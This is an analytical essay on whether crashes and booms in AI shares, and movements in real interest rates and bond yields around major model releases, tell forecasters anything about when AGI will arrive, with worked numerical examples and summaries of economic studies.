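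Economists disagree about the cause of excess volatility. Shiller noted that some observers attributed it to "animal spirits" or mass psychology. Others think investors have good reasons to demand higher returns at some times than at others. An AGI forecaster doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because neither a change of mood nor a change in required returns is news about AI.

These results describe the whole American market over many decades, and AI shares may behave differently. According to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals*, earnings and earnings forecasts rose quickly alongside AI share prices in 2026, so the ratio of American share prices to forecast earnings did not rise. A forecaster can compare prices with earnings forecasts after any large move. If both rise by 30%, the likely explanation is news about companies' income.

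However, earnings forecasts usually cover only a year or two. If investors came to expect AGI in ten years, share prices would rise while next year's forecast earnings stayed the same, so the rise would look like a change in sentiment. A boom that earnings fully explain is better evidence that current AI products sell well than that AGI is near.

A forecaster who tries to subtract the effect of falling interest rates from a rise in share prices would subtract too much by assuming that the whole decline in rates had raised prices. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, found that only 35% of the decline in American interest rates came from pure discounting, so only a fraction of it passed through directly to share prices. Rates can also fall because people expect slower growth, for example, which lowers expected income.

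### Capability, adoption and profit

News about an AI company's future income can itself concern three different things: what AI systems can do, how quickly customers adopt them, and how much of the resulting value the company keeps. A simple way to combine them is:

income = value AI could create × share of that value customers use × share the companies keep

Suppose AI could create $1,000 billion of value a year, customers use 40% of that potential, and AI companies keep 10% of the value customers get. The companies would earn $40 billion. If better models raise the potential value to $1,500 billion and customers still use 40% of it, but competition halves the share that companies keep, their income falls to $30 billion. Share prices could therefore fall by a quarter in a year when AI's potential value rose by half.

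Only AI capability bears directly on when AGI will arrive. If a laboratory gives away a model as good as its rivals' paid ones, the rivals' shares may fall even though AI has not become less capable. A training method that needs a tenth as many chips could bring AGI nearer and still lower chipmakers' share prices. A merger between two AI companies could raise their shares by letting them charge more, without changing their models.

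Adoption is indirect evidence of capability because customers tend to buy systems that work, which is why the AI Futures Project took account of the revenue of coding tools. But a hospital may take years to approve a system that already works well, and an office may buy one that its staff hardly use.

Looking at which shares moved therefore helps. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* treats AI as several linked markets, and trouble can arise in one without the others. If chipmakers fall while companies that buy computing power rise, cheaper computing is a likelier explanation than disappointing AI. A fall across all AI-related shares is harder to interpret, because either general disappointment with AI or a rise in discount rates would cause it.

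### How far a 40% fall should move a forecast

Suppose surprise moves in AI shares follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40% a year, so a surprise fall of 40% makes a bad year but not an extraordinary one. Suppose also that news about AI capability accounts for 10% of the variance of these moves, as it would if, for example, half the variance came from news about income and a fifth of that half concerned capability. The other 90% is noise for the forecaster.

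The best estimate is then that capability news accounts for 10% of any move. In a 40% fall, bad capability news accounts for an estimated 4 percentage points, and other causes account for the remaining 36.

To convert those 4 points into a change in the forecast, the forecaster has to know how much capability news would move it. Suppose they give AGI by some date a 50% chance, and seeing all of a typical year's capability news directly would move that by ten points. If capability news accounts for 10% of the variance in share prices, a typical year's news moves prices by 12.6% (40% multiplied by the square root of 0.1). News that moves prices by 4% is about a third as large, so it should lower the forecast by about three points, from 50% to 47%. A surprise rise of 40% should raise it to 53%.

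| Capability's share of the variance | Estimated capability part of a 40% fall | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| 10% | 4 points | −3.2 points |
| 25% | 10 points | −5 points |
| 50% | 20 points | −7.1 points |

The shares in the first column are guesses, but raising the share from 2% to 50%, a 25-fold increase, makes the update only five times as large.

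Equal market moves should no longer lead to equal updates if falls are noisier than rises. Suppose the capability news is the same as in the 10% case, but the noise has a standard deviation of 50% below the most likely return and 30% above it. A return 40 points below the most likely one then lowers the forecast by 1.9 points, while a return 40 points above it raises the forecast by 4.8. The updates still average zero, because returns below the most likely one outnumber those above it by about five to three. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that rises are noisier, the fall lowers the forecast by 4.8 points and the rise raises it by 1.9.

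The dispute over whether crashes matter more than booms is therefore largely about which of them contains more noise.

### Pessimists who can't bet

One argument for paying more attention to crashes is that short selling can be difficult. A short seller bets against a share by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. When borrowing shares is expensive or impossible, pessimists who don't own the share can only stay out of the market. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the most optimistic investors then set the price.

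Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein added in 2003 that the pessimists' information can stay hidden until prices fall. Suppose one investor values a share at $120 and another, who cannot short it, values it at $100, so the price is $120. If the second investor discovers a serious problem and lowers their valuation to $60, the price does not change, because they were not going to buy anyway. Later the first investor has doubts and tries to sell. Other people expect the second investor to buy at about $100. When no bid comes at $100, $90 or $80, they infer that the second investor knows something bad, and the price falls much further than the first investor's doubts would justify.

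Optimists could always buy, so a rise does not reveal good news that had been kept out of prices. According to this theory, a crash is stronger evidence than a boom, although some of the news behind it may be months old.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2003, *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*) explain how a boom can push prices above even the optimists' own valuations. In their model, overconfident investors disagree about a company's prospects and can't sell short. A buyer gets the dividends and the option to resell to anyone who becomes more optimistic. Suppose two investors both think a share is worth $100, but expect that in a year one of them will value it at $120 and the other at $80, without knowing which. Whoever owns the share can keep it if they turn out to be the optimist, or otherwise sell it to the other investor for close to $120. Each might therefore pay almost $120 today (ignoring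 interest) for a share both value at $100. The expected disagreement would raise the price by almost a fifth without any news about the company.

Both theories depend on how hard short selling is. Shares in large listed chipmakers are usually easy to short, while most people have no practical way to bet against a privately held AI lab. The theories also concern information that pessimists keep to themselves, but people who doubt that AGI is near often publish their reasons, so a forecaster can read them without waiting for a crash.

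Even without short-selling limits, a downturn can make it easier to distinguish strong companies from weak ones. In *Revealing Downturns*, Schmalz and Zhuk (2018) found that American share prices from 1984 to 2012 reacted up to 70% more strongly to earnings news in downturns than in similar upturns. They argue that this happens because investors don't know how far a company's profits depend on the wider economy.

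Suppose a solid company earns $10 million in a normal year, and its earnings rise or fall by $0.5 million for each point the economy does better or worse than usual. A fragile company earns $6 million in a normal year, and its earnings rise or fall by $1 million per point. In a boom of eight points, both earn $14 million, so nobody can tell them apart. In a slump of eight points, the solid company earns $6 million and the fragile one loses $2 million.

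This asymmetry applies to good news as well as bad, so an AI company whose sales keep growing through a slump gives better evidence that its product is useful than one whose sales grow in a boom. The asymmetry is a reason for forecasters to study individual companies' results during a crash, but not a reason to treat the crash itself as bad news about AI.

### Forced sales and overreaction

Some investors sell during a crash because their lenders require it. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, and the lender caps the loan at 60% of the shares' value. If the price falls by 20%, the shares are worth $80 and the $50 loan is 62.5% of that. The investor has to sell $5 of shares and repay part of the loan to get back to the limit, even if their opinion of the company hasn't changed, and that sale may push the price down further. After a 20% rise, the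 investor may borrow more to buy more shares, but the lender doesn't require it.

Aiyagari and Gertler (1998), in *"Overreaction" of Asset Prices in General Equilibrium*, model traders who face such limits. The limits push prices below where they would otherwise be. A greater risk that the limits will apply can have a similar effect before anyone has to sell.

Share prices can also fall because the supply of shares increases. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers usually agree not to sell theirs for some months. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* cites evidence that many of these agreements expired as internet shares collapsed, greatly increasing the number of shares available to trade. If only the most optimistic investors were willing to pay the old price, they could not buy all the new shares at that price. A theory in which optimists set prices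 can therefore explain a crash that happens without any news.

Investors who have neither debts nor lock-ups may still overreact. *Stock Market Overreaction to Bad News in Good Times* (Veronesi, 1999) models dividends that grow at one of two rates, which switch at random. Investors have to infer which rate applies, and they dislike being uncertain about it. In good times, they are nearly sure that growth is high, so bad news lowers prices both by reducing expected income and by making investors less sure. In bad times, good news raises expected income but also makes them less sure that growth is low, so the two effects partly cancel.

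An invented pricing rule shows the difference. Suppose a share costs $50 + $100 × p − $50 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that growth is high and the last term is the penalty for uncertainty. If p falls from 95% to 80%, the price drops by about $21. If p rises from 5% to 20%, the price rises by only about $9. The probability changes by 15 percentage points in both cases, and without the penalty the price would change by $15 each time.

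On this account, a crash that ends a long boom exaggerates the bad news behind it, and the first rally after a slump understates the good news, so a forecaster should discount the crash and give the rally more weight. This conflicts with the short-selling argument, at least about the end of a boom. A crash might both release months of hidden pessimism and exaggerate it, and price data alone can't show how much of the fall comes from each.

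### How often large booms end in crashes

Forecasters can at least use past share returns to judge how surprising a crash should be. The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance, since prices that have risen steeply don't fall afterwards on average. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on American industries, using share returns from 1926 to 2014.

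"Bubbles for Fama" identifies 40 run-ups in the share prices of US industries between 1928 and 2012. To qualify, an industry needed at least ten companies, and its shares had to have returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, which excluded simple recoveries from a slump. The paper counts a crash if prices then fell by at least 40% from any point within the next two years, and a further boom if shares returned at least 40 percentage points more than the safe interest rate over those two years. It repeats the exercise for industry sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

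| Minimum rise over two years | American run-ups | Followed by a crash | Followed by a further boom | Run-ups in other countries | Followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

By comparison, an American industry had a 14% chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period, and a foreign sector had a 24% chance.

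Fama was right about average returns. After the 40 American run-ups, shares gained 7% on average in the first year and nothing over two years, about the same as the rest of the market. Losses in the industries that crashed offset gains in those that kept rising. Even among the 21 that crashed, prices rose a further 30% on average before the peak. Computer hardware shares met the 100% threshold in March 1999, more than doubled in the next year, and were 32% below their March 1999 level a year after that.

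The percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on few run-ups, some of which were parts of the same event. The 80 per cent figure represents 12 crashes after 15 run-ups, and four of the 40 run-ups came from the technology boom of the late 1990s.

A forecaster's expected update must be zero, so the crash rates also limit how much they can plan to react. Say a forecaster watches only for a crash, and would lower their probability of AGI by some date by four points if one came. The absence of a crash should then raise that probability by less than a point if crashes have a 14% chance, by about four and a half points after a 100% run-up, and by sixteen points after a 150% run-up. A forecaster who thinks AI shares have risen that much, and who wouldn't raise their probability much if no crash came, can't consistently make a large cut after a crash.

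Greenwood and colleagues also found that industries that crashed tended to have had rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, an accelerating price and larger gains among newer companies. Sales growth did not help predict which American run-ups would crash, although it had some predictive power abroad. If crashes mainly reflected weak demand for a technology, one might have expected sales to help predict them.

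Industries whose share prices crashed include cars in the late 1920s, electrical equipment and utilities in 1929, and software in 1999, but their technologies all remained in use.

### The dot-com crash and the spread of the internet

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer a reason shares in a new technology might boom and crash even if the technology succeeds. At first only a few small companies use it. Investors don't know how productive it will be, but a failure would barely affect their total wealth because they can spread their money across many companies. Good news raises expected income, so the shares go up.

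As the technology improves, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Its risks then become risks to everyone's wealth, and investors can no longer avoid them by diversifying. They demand a higher return, so the discount rate rises. In the model, the higher discount rate eventually outweighs the increase in expected income, and prices fall because adoption is becoming more likely.

Investors in the model don't expect the fall. The pattern appears only in hindsight, among technologies that the economy adopted, which are the ones historians study.

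Pástor and Veronesi find a matching pattern in the internet boom. They estimate that large-scale adoption of the internet became certain in 2002. The Nasdaq index reached its lowest point that year, and American productivity growth then accelerated sharply. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the wider market had doubled since 1997, and its volatility had tripled. They find similar evidence for American railways, which they think reached large-scale adoption around 1857, when railway shares fell further than others.

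If this mechanism applied to AI, the same-sign rule would fail near the end of the process, because a fall in AI shares could mean that transformative AI was closer. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that this is unlikely. They found that, with the model's standard settings, share prices crash only if the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the discount rate jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected adoption date forward only slightly, so the discount rate rises gradually and share prices keep going up.

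Gutierrez and Ready also found that internet companies' profitability fell sharply during the dot-com crash. It should have risen if good news about the internet had caused the crash. For companies held by large AI funds, share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, growing certainty about adoption is unlikely to be the reason, though they acknowledge that nobody can measure the probability of adoption precisely.

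Their criticism doesn't undermine the basic comparison between internet use and internet share prices. Internet use kept growing through the crash, so a forecaster who had used the Nasdaq to predict when most people would be online would have moved the date later for no reason. A forecaster who had used it to predict internet companies' profits would have done better, because the income news in the crash was about how much money the companies could make from a technology that people were adopting anyway.

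The dot-com crash is only one example, and people choose it because the internet succeeded. A list that included technologies that faded after their shares crashed would make crashes look more informative. The dot-com crash does show that a fall of more than half in technology shares needn't be bad news about the technology, but it doesn't show how often such a fall is bad news.

A crash can also come too late to undo the investment that preceded it. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a period of optimism that raises AI valuations and pays for new capital. If investors change their minds after enough capital has been built, valuations fall but the capital remains.

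### What a price adds to direct evidence

Many AGI forecasters already follow benchmark results and test new models themselves. According to the essayist Richard Hanania, people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while people who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to those working in the industry. Hanania belongs to the first group. When a critic told him that several measures of AI capability were growing exponentially and that extrapolating them implied very short timelines, he cited an article by the writer Ramez Naam suggesting that such graphs can mislead.

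Share prices can help a forecaster because they combine knowledge that no single person has. A supplier knows how many chips a laboratory has ordered, a software buyer knows whether their company is renewing its contract, and an engineer knows whether a new data centre is running. Each can trade on that knowledge or sell research to someone who will. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, which pundits may not. Sales figures provide a check on benchmarks, which can overstate what a model will do in a real office.

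One argument against using share prices to forecast AGI is that most investors are trying to predict profits over the next few years. They may have no special knowledge of whether current methods can lead to AGI, and many could make the same trades whether they expected it in 2035 or 2070. Specialists outside the market may know more, but their knowledge affects prices only when someone with enough money believes them. Combining the opinions of many investors who have not studied the question may still produce a poor forecast.

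Investors probably know more than AI researchers about the demand for AI products, and less about what the next generation of models will be able to do. So a forecaster who knows the research well but not the business would learn more from a share price than one who knows both.

Investors have every reason to forecast dividends well, yet share prices add less to a forecast of dividends than past earnings do. In *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, Campbell and Shiller used American data from 1871 to 1986 to find the best forecast of the value of future dividends. It put between two thirds and three quarters of the weight on a long average of past earnings, and the rest on the current price. Share prices are more closely connected to dividends than to AGI, so a forecaster with good capability evidence should probably give share prices even less weight when forecasting AGI.

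In the signal-extraction example, capability news accounted for 10% of the variance of returns, and a 40% fall lowered the forecast by about three points. Suppose the forecaster has already seen four fifths of that news (measured by its variance) and it was neither good nor bad. Only the remaining fifth can still surprise them, so the best estimate of how much of the fall reflects bad capability news they missed shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.9. The forecast should then drop by about 0.7 points instead of three.

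When shares fall after bad news that forecasters have already seen, they should first estimate how much that news would have lowered the price, then update only on the rest of the fall. If the news was good and shares fell anyway, they should update on more than the observed fall, because the news alone would have raised the price.

A forecaster can also respond to an unexplained fall by looking for its cause. A cancelled data centre may affect how much computing power laboratories will have, while a price war between AI companies is weak evidence about AGI. If the cause is that a laboratory's new model has failed to improve on the last one, the forecaster can examine the model directly and ignore the share price.

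## What interest rates show about market beliefs on AI

Government bonds avoid some of the problems of share prices because their payments don't depend on which company profits from AI. Bond prices depend on how much people value future money compared with money today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this makes long-term real interest rates a better guide to AI timelines than share prices.

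People who expect AI to make them much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, since an extra dollar will mean less to them later. People who expect AI to have killed everyone by then have no reason to save for that date. Either belief leads people to save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Share prices are harder to interpret because shares could gain from abundance but would be worthless after extinction.

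### A formula for the real interest rate

In its simplest form, the theory says:

real interest rate = time preference + annual extinction risk + risk aversion × growth

Time preference is the return people want merely for waiting. Risk aversion measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to someone who is getting richer. At a value of 1, the dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much. Growth means growth in consumption per person. (Chow and colleagues count extinction risk as part of time preference, and write risk aversion as the inverse of people's willingness to shift consumption between years.)

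With a time preference of 1%, a risk aversion of 1, no extinction risk and 1% growth, the real interest rate is 2%, which is close to what rich countries pay. If growth rose to 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but extinction risk were 5% a year, the rate would be 7%.

These figures assume that investors are certain about future growth. If they are unsure, the rate rises much less. Take a bond that pays $100, after inflation, in thirty years. With 1% growth throughout, it sells for about $55. If investors knew that growth would jump to 30% after ten years, they would expect to be over 200 times richer by the time the bond paid, and would give only about 35 cents for it. Most investors would be somewhere in between:

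| Investors' probability of 30% growth after ten years | Price of the bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $50 | 2.4% |
| 20% | $44 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $28 | 4.4% |
| 80% | $11 | 7.5% |
| 100% | $0.35 | 20.7% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about a fifth, but because that loss is spread over thirty years, the yield rises by only 0.75 percentage points. A 20% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect.

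Even if this theory is right, equal moves in yields don't imply equal changes in belief. From the 20% row, a half-point rise in the yield implies that investors give explosive growth a 31% chance, and a half-point fall implies that they give it 7%. The probability moves in the same direction as the yield, but it rises by 11 points in the first case and falls by 13 in the second.

In the forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on thirty- to fifty-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical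 norms. He thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from central banks' fight against inflation, and that markets were not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence.

That wording is rightly cautious because, although a rate of 2.75% is close to the 20% row of the table, nobody knows what the rate would be if investors ignored AI. If it would be 2%, investors may be giving explosive growth a substantial chance, and if it would be 2.75%, they are giving it none. The level of real rates is good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an economic explosion within thirty years, but it doesn't show whether they consider one fairly unlikely or nearly impossible. Halperin also said that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

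### How well the formula fits the data

With a risk aversion of 1, the formula implies that each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the real rate. Chow and colleagues tested this with surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, comparing expected growth over ten years with the real yield on ten-year government bonds. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, an extra point of expected output growth was associated with a real rate 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary yields, the figure was only 0.19. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which gave estimates between 0.2 and 1, averaging 0.53.

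Rates tend to rise with expected growth, but by about half as much as in the example. Changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, so most movements in yields have other causes. Expected growth has never reached 30% in any country in the data, so applying these estimates to transformative AI means extrapolating a long way.

The evidence on extinction risk is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite research showing that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but neither concerns a danger to everyone at once.

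Growth can also fail to raise rates. When growth is uncertain, people save in case it turns out badly, and the formula gains another term:

− ½ × risk aversion² × variance of growth

If risk aversion is 2 and annual growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the precautionary-saving term lowers the interest rate by 8 points, enough to cancel the effect of 4 points of extra expected growth.

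*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point. If growth mainly gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar soon becomes less valuable to them. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, a rich person may still value another dollar highly and so have reason to save. In that case, expected growth might leave real interest rates unchanged, although expected extinction would still raise them.

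### Yields around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for direct evidence that AI news moves bond yields. Their July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about the future of AI from these releases and think AI could change the whole economy, US government bond yields should move around those dates. Chow and colleagues' theory suggests that yields should rise when the news is good.

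Yields fell on both ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-linked ones (TIPS), especially at maturities of five years or more. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields remained lower for about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi measured changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, and also over windows of 30 days on each side. They started before the release because some outsiders, such as safety testers, get early access to models. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so the windows often overlap. To handle this, they used a regression that allows several releases to affect the same day.

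Bond yields move for many reasons, and thirty dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways how often chance alone would produce such a fall. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were real releases, and checked how often these produced an equally extreme change. In a time-shift test, they kept the real dates and slid the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for laboratories timing releases in response to each other, but to run it they had to drop the releases after 7 July 2025.

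They also classified each release by how the median date on the Metaculus question about the first general AI system moved over the 15-day window. They called a release "faster" if the median moved earlier and "slower" if it moved later. There were 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones. The table gives p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The p-values are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

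| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Faster | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Faster | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Slower | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Slower | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

By the usual 0.05 significance threshold, the evidence of an effect for faster releases is fairly strong over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one, which includes more unrelated news. There is no sign of an effect for slower releases.

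The result for faster releases kept its direction when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. However, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and it is not obvious that enough people had seen the models by then to move one of the largest markets in the world.

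### Why yields fell around faster releases but did not rise around slower ones

The slower releases may not have been bad news. That would explain investors' response more simply than the asymmetry forecasters argue about, in which investors react to good AI news and ignore bad news.

Andrews and Farboodi checked this against another Metaculus question, on whether AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040. Around the 13 slower releases, the probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed flat, for an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. Around the 17 faster releases, it rose seven times and fell once, for an average gain of 1.3 points. On this measure, the slower releases were mildly good news. The check is only suggestive, because nearly all the movement comes from the first year or so. From autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

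The passage of time supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow hypothesis, the median date for AGI moved 1.7 years later in a year without news, or about ten weeks later in a six-week window. A release that gave forecasters no new information could therefore count as slower, so the slower group probably mixes disappointing models with unremarkable ones.

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus median moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that they matched perfectly. Over 15 days, the correlation was 0.59 for twenty-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds. The further the Metaculus date moved toward the present, the more yields tended to fall. Both this correlation and the apparent asymmetry would appear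 if investors responded steadily to AI news and the dividing line between good and bad news were in the wrong place. Over 30 days, the correlations dropped to 0.17 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.441, so the result depends heavily on the choice of window.

Other markets don't show the same one-sided pattern. The gap between corporate and government bond yields, which widens when investors worry more about corporate defaults, grew significantly around slower releases and shrank only slightly around faster ones, so corporate lenders seem to have reacted mainly to the bad news. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 index showed no clear pattern around either group, apart from short stretches early in the window. That is surprising if releases changed investors' view of the whole economy, although Nvidia's shares move so much from week to week that a modest effect could easily go undetected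 with thirty dates.

### Other samples of releases

The size of the fall is also a puzzle. In a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in probability add up to 2.93 points. The annual probability must therefore have started at 2.93% or higher, which compounds to at least a 59% chance over thirty years. It seems unlikely that bond investors believed this in November 2022, and even less likely that they stopped believing it because models improved over the next three years.

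*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that the effect depends on which models are in the sample. Nearly all the releases in the original study were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models.

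Yields on thirty-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The change was close to zero when both kinds were pooled. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests Björkegren couldn't distinguish the rise from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust.

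Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, but yields moved in opposite directions, which is a serious problem for inferring AGI timelines from yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and releases that moved it later. Bond investors may have been responding to who would own the technology, or who would borrow to use it, instead of how soon it would arrive. Andrews and Farboodi report that their pattern persists, with less statistical significance, when they add releases by Meta and DeepSeek, so the disagreement is partly about which open models to count.

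*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) used much narrower windows, from the day before a release to the day after. It studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded, using four daily estimates based on bond prices. It covered 26 release dates up to September 2025, and moved Andrews and Farboodi's date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. Around these dates, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. Andrews and Farboodi also found a fall, but a far larger one. Most of the fall they measured must have happened more than a day away from the release, where it is harder to attribute to the model.

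The natural rate of interest as a whole rose by about one percentage point after 2020. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of that rise, and news around the Federal Reserve's meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

PIMCO, an asset manager, reports a similar contrast. It tracked the real rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead. From January 2023, this rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 days with major AI releases, but rose by about 200 on all other days combined. Conservation of expected evidence helps explain part of this contrast. Investors know that a new model comes out every few weeks. If they expect a release to lower yields, they should also expect yields to drift up a little on days without one. Otherwise, they could profit predictably by buying bonds before each release.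 Release days are therefore a biased sample of AI news, because they exclude the days when the lack of a release was itself news.

A forecaster could draw opposite conclusions from real interest rates over the same years. Rates rose while AI advanced quickly, as Chow and colleagues would predict, but fell on the days when the advances became public.

### Why good AI news might lower yields

Economists have offered several explanations for the fall in yields around releases, and most drop the assumption that everyone gains equally from AI.

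In Caleb Maresca's model, some people own risky assets, such as shares, and others depend on wages. The safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI may lower the rate by shifting wealth away from the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. If these people expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the simple formula with a time preference of 1% and a risk aversion of 1 gives a real rate of 0%, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

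A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. They lend only if the return is high enough to keep up with other households, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In both models, people expect transformative AI and worry about being left behind.

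*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, shows how much the price of AI shares depends on who loses from AI. It models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 75% of what it had before. The household buys AI shares as insurance because they pay off if the leap happens. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening in each period, AI shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares.

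Chen models shares, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that a similar mechanism could raise bond prices, since a safe bond also pays when the household is poor. Chen's figures make it possible to estimate how much. With a risk aversion of 4, as Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. The table shows how a 1% annual chance of three different outcomes would change the yield on a one-year safe bond:

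| Outcome with a 1% chance each year | Value of a dollar afterwards | Change in the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | +1.0 points |
| Everyone consumes 50% more | 0.2 | +0.8 points |
| The households that price bonds consume 25% less | 3.2 | −2.2 points |

If investors think a leap in AI would bring either shared gains or displacement, yields fall on net whenever displacement makes up more than about 27% of the combined probability. Investors who agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore push yields in opposite directions because they disagree about who will benefit.

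In Caballero's account of the AI boom, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, interest rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer, because the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have. People who save 10% of a $100 billion gain add $10 billion to savings, while people who save half add $50 billion. The extra savings lower interest rates, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI.

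Another explanation, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, is that good AI news lowers the yield investors want on American government debt by making the debt safer. They argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than spending. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested this by looking at the price of insurance against a government default, which should have fallen around releases if investors had become less worried about one. They found no strong pattern, but the insurance covers only five years and the argument is mainly about the long run.

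PIMCO emphasises that workers may save more because they fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi separated the effect of uncertainty from the effects of expected growth and extreme outcomes, and found that uncertainty had almost no effect. But their method assumes a single representative household, so it might miss workers' fears if shareholders felt more secure at the same time.

There are also reasons to expect interest rates to move in the opposite direction. Companies that believe in AI borrow heavily to build data centres, and more demand for loans raises interest rates. Halperin thought this was probably happening already in March 2026. Central bankers also disagree about the direction. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve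 chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

### From a change in yields to a forecast

Forecasters can't apply either symmetry rule to bond yields until economists agree on whether a fall in yields makes AGI seem nearer or further away. A forecaster who cites Chow and colleagues when yields rise, and Andrews and Farboodi when they fall, will conclude that AGI is getting nearer in both cases.

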